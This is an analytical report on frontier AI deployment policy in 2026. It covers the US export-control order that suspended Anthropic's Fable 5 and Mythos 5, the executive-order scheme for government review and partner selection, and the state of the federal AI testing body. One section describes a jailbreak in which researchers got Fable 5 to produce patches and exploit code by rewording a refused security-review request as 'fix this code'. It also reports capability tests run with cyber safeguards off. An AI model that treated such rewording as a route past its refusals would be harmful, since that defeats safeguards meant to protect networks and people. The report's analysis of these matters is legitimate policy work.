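Such a company should keep a second model ready, preferably from another developer, since the fallback will not help if the same order or outage affects both. It should also run its software on the second model for a day every few months, because prompts written for one model often work badly on another, and the company needs to find those problems before an emergency.

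### Do slow releases hurt defenders?

Attackers don't wait for a developer to release its model, so each week of delay takes away time defenders could spend fixing flaws. Strict limits after release have the same effect, and OpenAI accepts that its limits on GPT-6.2 hinder some legitimate vulnerability research.

The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and asked models to steal an administrator's encrypted password. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, relaying The Guardian, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, though more slowly, while OpenAI's earlier models never did.

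The test network was simpler than a real one and had no security staff watching it, so the test doesn't show that Astra could steal from a well-run company unnoticed. But it does suggest that delaying Astra's release by 27 days held back a capability that earlier OpenAI models lacked. Releasing Astra without safeguards in early August would have given that capability to intruders as well as defenders, and intruders need only one unpatched system to get in.

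Defenders can also use the waiting time. After the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, retire outdated ones and rehearse their response to an attack. They can do all of this without access to Astra. OpenAI's public warning on 7 August gave defenders nearly four weeks to start, which is a good reason for developers to announce a dangerous capability before they release it. However, these precautions won't repair undiscovered flaws, and defenders need the model to find and fix those.

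The order of the stages therefore matters more than the total length of the plan. Suppose Heron's security partners can fix 50 serious flaws a week, and an equivalent open-weight model will appear 26 weeks after staff start using Heron. Under the plan above, partners start after 7 weeks and have 19 weeks to work, enough to fix 950 flaws. If they started alongside the outside testers, they would gain 3 weeks and fix 150 more. Delaying the general release by another month would not reduce the number of flaws they fix.

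Letting the security firms start early would add little risk, because the outside testers mostly check whether strangers can jailbreak the public version, and the firms are allowed to write exploits anyway. The firms would still need vetting, secure logins and monitoring from the first day. The developer should shorten their wait and keep the full testing period for the public release, where a mistake would reach 5 million people.

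## When a government orders access cut: the June 2026 export-control letter

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company an export-control letter ordering it to cut access. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Deployment plans usually assume that the developer decides when to withdraw a model. Most accounts come from Anthropic, administration officials, or unnamed people close to either side.

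### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and that the government did not object. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval.

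On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The evidence for this deadline is that source's account. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order, attributes the 90-minute deadline to the written order instead. That conflicts with the source's account, in which the deadline passed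 at 2:30pm, nearly three hours before the written order arrived.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21pm. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' copy of a Bloomberg report. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who sent the letter, also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

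The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, recorded when Fable 5 became unavailable. Willison's script sent the model a greeting about once a minute. It got a reply at 9:57pm and an error at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

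### Who got access back, and when

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the more than 100 organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

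The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique.

| Period | Fable 5 for the public | Mythos 5 for approved US organisations | Mythos 5 for international partners | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 June | Off | Off | Off | Barred from both models |
| 26–30 June | Off | Returning | Off | Allowed to use Mythos 5 only |
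| From 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own services, then on cloud platforms | On | Still under discussion with the government | Allowed to use both models |

Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first because the government could list the organisations that used it. Nobody could make such a list for Fable 5, which was open to the public. The government also exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees, so the organisations did not have to check nationality. Oddly, for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards.

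Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got Fable 5 back "soon after" 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which gives no exact date.

The return of the international partners in Project Glasswing is harder to date. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the same situation in July.

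Only one later report, from a weak source, describes a foreign body regaining access. 0dev's *Anthropic grants EU cybersecurity agency access to test restricted Mythos 5 model* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got permission to test Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, after White House restrictions had delayed the talks. Mythos 5.1 came out in September, so ENISA probably waited more than two months after the controls ended. There is no public date for when the whole group regained access, and its members may have regained it at different times.

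### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked several Claude models to review it all for security issues. After Fable 5 refused, the researchers asked the models to "fix this code".

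This time Fable 5 produced patches, according to Fortune's *Fix this code* (2026), and the researchers manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. A patch can help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It says Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, withholding Fable 5 from China would not have kept these particular findings from anyone there.

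Anthropic's tests suggest that the report did not reveal a new capability, but they do not show how far a more determined team could have taken the technique. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. Sources told Axios that Amazon had described the danger differently, as access to portions of Mythos that threatened national security.

Moussouris supports Anthropic's reading. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She is a useful outside check, but Anthropic chose her, and Axios reported that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat".

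Fable 5 refused a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded it. That is a jailbreak in the usual sense, so *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on the affair, goes too far in concluding that there was none. But the jailbreak seems to have been minor. If weaker models really can do everything in the report, the finding would rate 0 on Anthropic's later severity scale.

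### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the government had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that Amodei refused and that the government then acted reluctantly. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports him saying that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

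A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem as "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Sacks combined a request to withdraw the model with a request to fix the jailbreak. There is good evidence that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model, since officials say it did, the model stayed up all afternoon, and the company argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak does not justify a recall. The evidence that it refused to fix the jailbreak is much weaker. If the Anthropic source is right about the deadline, the company had 90 minutes and could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in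 that time, so it could only have satisfied the government that afternoon by withdrawing the model.

It is also unclear whether officials asked for a delay before the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an early Axios report in which an official claimed that the administration "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models". That sounds like a request made before 9 June, but Axios' fuller account places the attempt early on Friday 12 June, when customers had already been using Fable 5 for three days.

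The government gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Sacks cited the jailbreak. An official quoted by Transformer wanted the model locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger. Each reason implied a different condition for lifting the order, and Sacks's was the only one Anthropic could have met by changing its product.

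An earlier dispute may explain the letter's emphasis on foreign military intelligence. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The source close to Anthropic identified the entity as a global telecom company and said that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat. Whichever account is right, export controls are meant for problems like a foreign customer with ties to a rival government, not for a safeguard that an American could bypass just as easily.

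Jeffrey Kessler gave another official account at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. But if that centre judged Fable 5's original safeguards to be very strong, as Anthropic says, the government still has to explain why an emergency order was justified.

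### Customers and staff during the suspension

The order was aimed at foreigners, but American customers lost access too. API calls to Fable 5 returned an error recommending Opus 4.8, which remained available, but customers had to switch themselves. Switching could be slow for regulated businesses. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to review their promises to clients, data-handling rules and validation procedures before moving work to another model. It also advised them to record when access stopped and which model replaced Fable 5.

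Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. A nationality check would have let its American staff keep using the model, but Legion would still have had to block its Canadian employees from its own product, or from the parts that used Fable 5.

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using or working on the models, so some engineers could not help test or repair the safeguards that the government wanted fixed.

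The suspension also harmed people who defend networks by taking away a tool they used, though nobody has published a count of the repairs they had to postpone. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argues that an order meant to stop attackers instead hurt defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors gain ground. The gain for Chinese companies is harder to judge, since the models were off for only 18 days.

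After Fable 5 returned, some customers complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. These are users' impressions rather than measurements, although the coding complaints are consistent with the new classifier's extra false alarms.

### How the law was supposed to work

Suppose Camille, a French citizen on a work visa in San Francisco, sends Fable 5 a question. Anthropic needs a licence to answer her only if all of the following are true:

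1. The Export Administration Regulations cover the model. They apply to goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item.
2. Commerce has a legal ground for restricting the model. Lutnick cited two. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
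3. Commerce can impose the requirement by letter. It used an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a named item. BIS does not have to publish a rule first.
4. Camille is a foreign person. She is, but she would stop being one if she became a permanent resident.
5. Answering her counts as an export. Camille is in California, so Commerce has to rely on the idea of a deemed export. Under section 734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country where she most recently held citizenship or permanent residency, in this case France.

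If Camille moved back to Paris, Commerce would no longer need the deemed-export rule, but it would still have to show that Anthropic's answering her questions counts as exporting the model.

### Why lawyers call the order novel

The main difficulty is that Camille gets answers from the model but never sees its weights, source code or design. In a note on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside export controls if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it restricted Fable 5.

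Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in a 2016 rule BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The essay suggests Commerce might reply that rivals can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities, so access might amount to handing over the technology bit by bit. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

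The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that each answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. The argument could work for a request to design a restricted weapon component, but not for Camille's request to correct a cover letter. It also doesn't match the order, in which Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to make.

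Commerce has a much better case for applying the order to Anthropic employees who handle the weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) regards as the technology itself. But these engineers are few, and nearly everyone the order affected was an ordinary customer, for whom Commerce's case is weakest.

Mayer Brown also objects to treating the model as a controlled item. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. If a model is "technology", Commerce should be able to name the item that the technology helps someone develop, produce or use, but Lutnick's letter named no such item.

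Harvard Law Review's essay discusses an exception for software that its owner has already disseminated widely. Anthropic could argue that this exception covers Fable 5, but that would conflict with its best defence, which is that customers never receive the model. If they never receive it, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them. A court might let the company argue both points in the alternative, but it could not accept both about the same users.

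The order also reached far beyond the risk it cited. As written, it covered a Canadian hospital as well as a Russian intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported capabilities. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

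On 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House that the government had not carried out an interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one. This answers the question for letters under section 744.22, but not clearly for the interim controls.

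The order may still have been lawful. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible when the order came out, and courts often defer to the government on national security. But the argument that Commerce may treat access as an export is new, and it conflicts with what BIS had told companies for more than a decade.

### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to foreign persons' remote use of controlled items when that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through cloud services because they cannot buy them. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

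The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, still lists it there. The latest dated evidence of its status is FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a 25 June endorsement that treats the bill as pending.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce does not yet have this power. The Senate sponsors similarly noted in December 2025 that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). This is useful evidence but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already claims. The bill would settle only part of the dispute over Fable 5. Commerce would no longer have to prove that answering a prompt releases the model,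 but it would still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

A court could have decided these questions in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Legion sued in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order, and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5's answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic emergencies protects from some controls. That protection would matter mainly if the government relied on its emergency powers instead, because the Export Control Reform Act does not contain it.

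Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the government could use the same theory again. Any customer who challenges a short suspension will probably face the same problem, since access may return before the court decides. Anthropic would be better placed to bring a test case, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

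### Was it a licence to release?

The order formally required a licence only for foreigners. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, argues that the United States now has a licensing regime for frontier AI but does not want to admit it. Transformer argues that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used export controls because they were available.

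The evidence for this is fairly strong. Before sending the letter, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether. One told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, whoever its users were. The government kept its influence after lifting the controls. From 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a partner in Paris or Tokyo, but it continued to coordinate that access with officials.

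But "regime" suggests more order than there was. Under an ordinary licensing system, a developer knows which models need a licence, what tests they have to pass, how long a decision takes and where to appeal. Anthropic knew none of these things in June. It faced a licence requirement that applied to it alone, which other companies could reasonably take as a warning.

The government needs some power to act quickly. If someone published a universal jailbreak for a model that can break into hospitals or power companies, attackers could start using it within hours, while an ordinary rule takes months to write. Officials might also have to keep their reasons secret for a time, because describing the technique would help people copy it. Temporarily switching off a hosted model is seriously disruptive, but it is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid.

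Several critics of the June order accept that the government should have some power to block AI models. *The Once and Future Fable 3* calls the affair "about as stupid as it could have been", but argues that the White House must be able to take a model offline for a good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

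The need for speed justifies issuing an order before a full investigation, but the government should still tell the company what would end the order. A better emergency power would let the government cut access to a model at once, but require it to give the developer written evidence within a few days, have its claim independently tested, and renew the order by a fixed date or let it lapse. The four House members asked for some of this when they pressed Lutnick on his evidence, his criteria for restoring access and who would make the decision.

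An emergency order should also match the danger. If the problem is a jailbreak, the government could require the developer to block the affected capability for every user and leave the rest of the model running. The June order would in principle have barred a Canadian nurse from using Fable 5 while letting an American criminal keep using it.

Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed to the president's executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily show the government their models before release. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not cooperate.

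## When a government reviews models and selects who gets them first

The voluntary scheme that Kessler pointed to comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Under the scheme, a developer shows the government its most capable models early, and they choose the first outside users together. The developer still runs the model, but officials gain a say in stages of deployment planning that the developer would otherwise control alone.

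### What the order provides

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design the scheme. It would work roughly like this:

1. The government measures how well AI models can hack, using a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
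2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners. These organisations get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

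Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so the scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the June export controls a stark contradiction of that clause. Legally, they probably did not contradict it, because the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, and Commerce claimed authority under those laws. A developer therefore cannot count on section 3(c) to protect it from an export-control order.

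### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and there is no limit on how long they can have it before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the developer and the government might never release the model more widely. News reports, such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

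An earlier draft would have given the government more time, 90 days, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Trump pulled that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

The delay to security partners depends on when the developer starts the review. In the plan for Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, staff use it for four weeks, outside testers for three, and security partners start on day 49. If the government gets access by day 19, a full 30-day review causes no delay. If the developer waits until the outside testers start on day 28, the partners cannot begin until day 58. At 50 fixes a week, that nine-day delay would mean about 64 fewer fixes.

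The order doesn't define "trusted partner", so the calculation is less certain. If Heron's outside testers count as trusted partners, a full review would have to start two days before the developer's own staff began using the model. A developer should settle the definition with officials before it promises anyone a date.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Officials began to influence releases before they had finished designing the scheme. OpenAI gave the White House a preview of GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, and two days later OpenAI released it only to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

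That wording could mean that officials approved the partners or only that they knew who the partners were. AsiaOne reports roughly 20 approved customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sends the government a list and gets feedback on it, but that they could not share details of how the White House makes its decisions.

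OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the phased release. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold but could create unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. Still, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch, so OpenAI probably would not have limited the release without the government's request.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the public got the model the next day, after a limited preview of 13 days.

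| Question | The order's text | GPT-5.6 in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified hacking threshold | OpenAI limited the release five weeks before the threshold was due |
| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and the government select together | About 20 customers, after OpenAI sent officials a list |
| When can the public have the model? | No rule | After the administration's reported green light |
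| How can the developer object? | No procedure, and no rights that a court would enforce | Altman spoke to Lutnick, and OpenAI said the process should not become the long-term default |

The third row is the most important. The order does not mention the date of public release, but the government's request delayed it. A developer that plans its launch from the order's text alone will underestimate how long officials can delay it.

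### Joining the partner list

Before June, Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing and OpenAI chose who could use its most capable cyber models. By mid-July the White House was dictating who got access to both companies' new models, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources and summarised in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Her article adds that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now needed government approval, and calls the government's programme Gold Eagle.

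The White House responded that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true if a developer is free to stay out of the programme but needs approval for its partners once it has joined.

In its statement of 30 June, reproduced in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to "coordinate with the government" on widening Glasswing. A foreign partner waiting for Mythos 5 therefore could not tell from the regulations when it would get the model.

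Companies that wanted to become partners had little guidance. In June, the law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order contained no criteria for choosing partners. It advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early, according to *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership was in high demand among US companies, but that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

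That advice suits a company with a Washington office, but small organisations will find it harder to follow. Section 2 of the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But without published criteria, a utility cannot tell whether it has been overlooked or would never qualify.

The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners. The maturity and criticality ratings from the differential-access method would be a good start. Applicants could then see how secure they have to be and how much weight officials give to the number of people who depend on them. The government should also say which office accepts applications and how long a decision takes.

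### The unpublished framework

At the end of July, it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would be truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Industry partners were due to discuss it at the White House the next day.

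The public still could not read the framework five weeks later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to the text.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills worry the NSA most. But these reasons don't apply to the rules of the process. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the US government kept its assessment methods classified but published the key lengths covered by its export rules on encryption. Companies could then work out their obligations for themselves.

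An equivalent rule for AI is harder to write. Some laws and proposals set a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in California's SB 1047 bill. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, but De Mooy points out that further training that uses little computing can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold. A hacking test measures the danger more directly, but the developer learns the result only once the model exists. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen, based on computing or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review while the detailed tests stay classified.

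She also proposes that developers be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. This default may matter more than the length of the review, because without it, a developer that has heard nothing after 30 days does not know whether releasing the model will prompt another letter from Commerce.

### The testing body

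The Commerce Department already had a body for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

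The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a weak institution. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration reportedly ordered the centre to stop issuing public reports on models. A published report would have let outsiders check what Anthropic and Kessler each said about the centre's work on Fable 5.

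The centre is also moving closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information of a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other.

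Supporters of the change think it could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the change was needed. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the AI industry.

The critics' concern is stronger while the results stay secret. If CAISI published its methods and findings on a fixed schedule, an official who wanted to change a conclusion would have to do it in public. Some findings, such as a working jailbreak, would have to stay classified, but the centre could still publish which models it had tested, how long it had tested them and the overall results.

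### Sharing models with foreign institutes

Developers also give their models to testers in other countries. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that his team had built a jailbreak "within a few hours of access", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The jailbreak worked for single questions and answers. The institute therefore had the model by launch day, before the US framework existed.

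The executive order doesn't forbid this kind of sharing but might delay it. RUSI interprets the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview, which would make British testers wait for up to 30 days. But the text refers only to a "release" to other trusted partners, and a developer could argue that giving a few testers access is not a release. Conner lists this question as still open, though the unpublished framework may settle it.

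At least one developer has still given the UK institute a less guarded model. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, as described in the section on deployment plans. That test does not show whether the institute had to wait for the US review to finish.

The US government has some reason to want to test models before its allies do. Every extra tester has a login that someone could steal, and an allied intelligence service might use a new model for its own hacking. But delaying allied testing would waste expertise, because the British institute is much better funded than CAISI. And if the institute finds a serious flaw after the trusted partners have the model, they have already been exposed to it. A developer should ask for written confirmation that allied institutes can test the model during the US review.

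Allied governments want a role in the process too. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that partners should apply similar standards together, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The UAE's request goes well beyond early testing because it would give other countries influence over the standards.

### Is it already a licence?

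Critics on both the left and the right say that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that the order established a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval. An article from the Center for American Progress argues that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let the president determine the standards for a model, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Adam Conner wrote both that article and *The Many Open Questions*, so the two should not count as independent support.

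The two articles show that OpenAI changed its plans when asked and waited for a reply. A company would do this under a licensing system, but it might also do it because it valued good relations with the government. Neither article shows that officials would have stopped OpenAI from launching without permission.

The main argument for keeping the process voluntary is speed. The order says the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic in mid-June, warning two weeks later that the country should not abandon its "pro-innovation" strategy. A voluntary scheme is also easier to change as the models change. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies taking part may get closer help with security from defence and civilian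 agencies.

Those benefits reach only the developers that take part. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues for making the review mandatory because a voluntary one cannot bind a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or changes its mind. It also argues that hacking is a good place to start because the results are relatively objective. A model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, whereas experts disagree about how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

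This is a strong argument for reviewing American developers, but a US law would not stop a company in China from publishing its weights. De Mooy notes that new risks can arise when several models and tools work together, and a hacking test of one model may miss them.

Mandatory review has some support within the industry. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations and that no lab should make the decision alone. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, which quotes him, questions such offers. It argues that a process based on personal access to officials suits large companies, because they can influence the rules while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. Making the process mandatory without changing who writes the rules would entrench that advantage.

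Others worry more about what a president could do with the partner list. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the government gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election but denies it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but voters could not easily find out if it had, because neither the criteria nor the full list is public.

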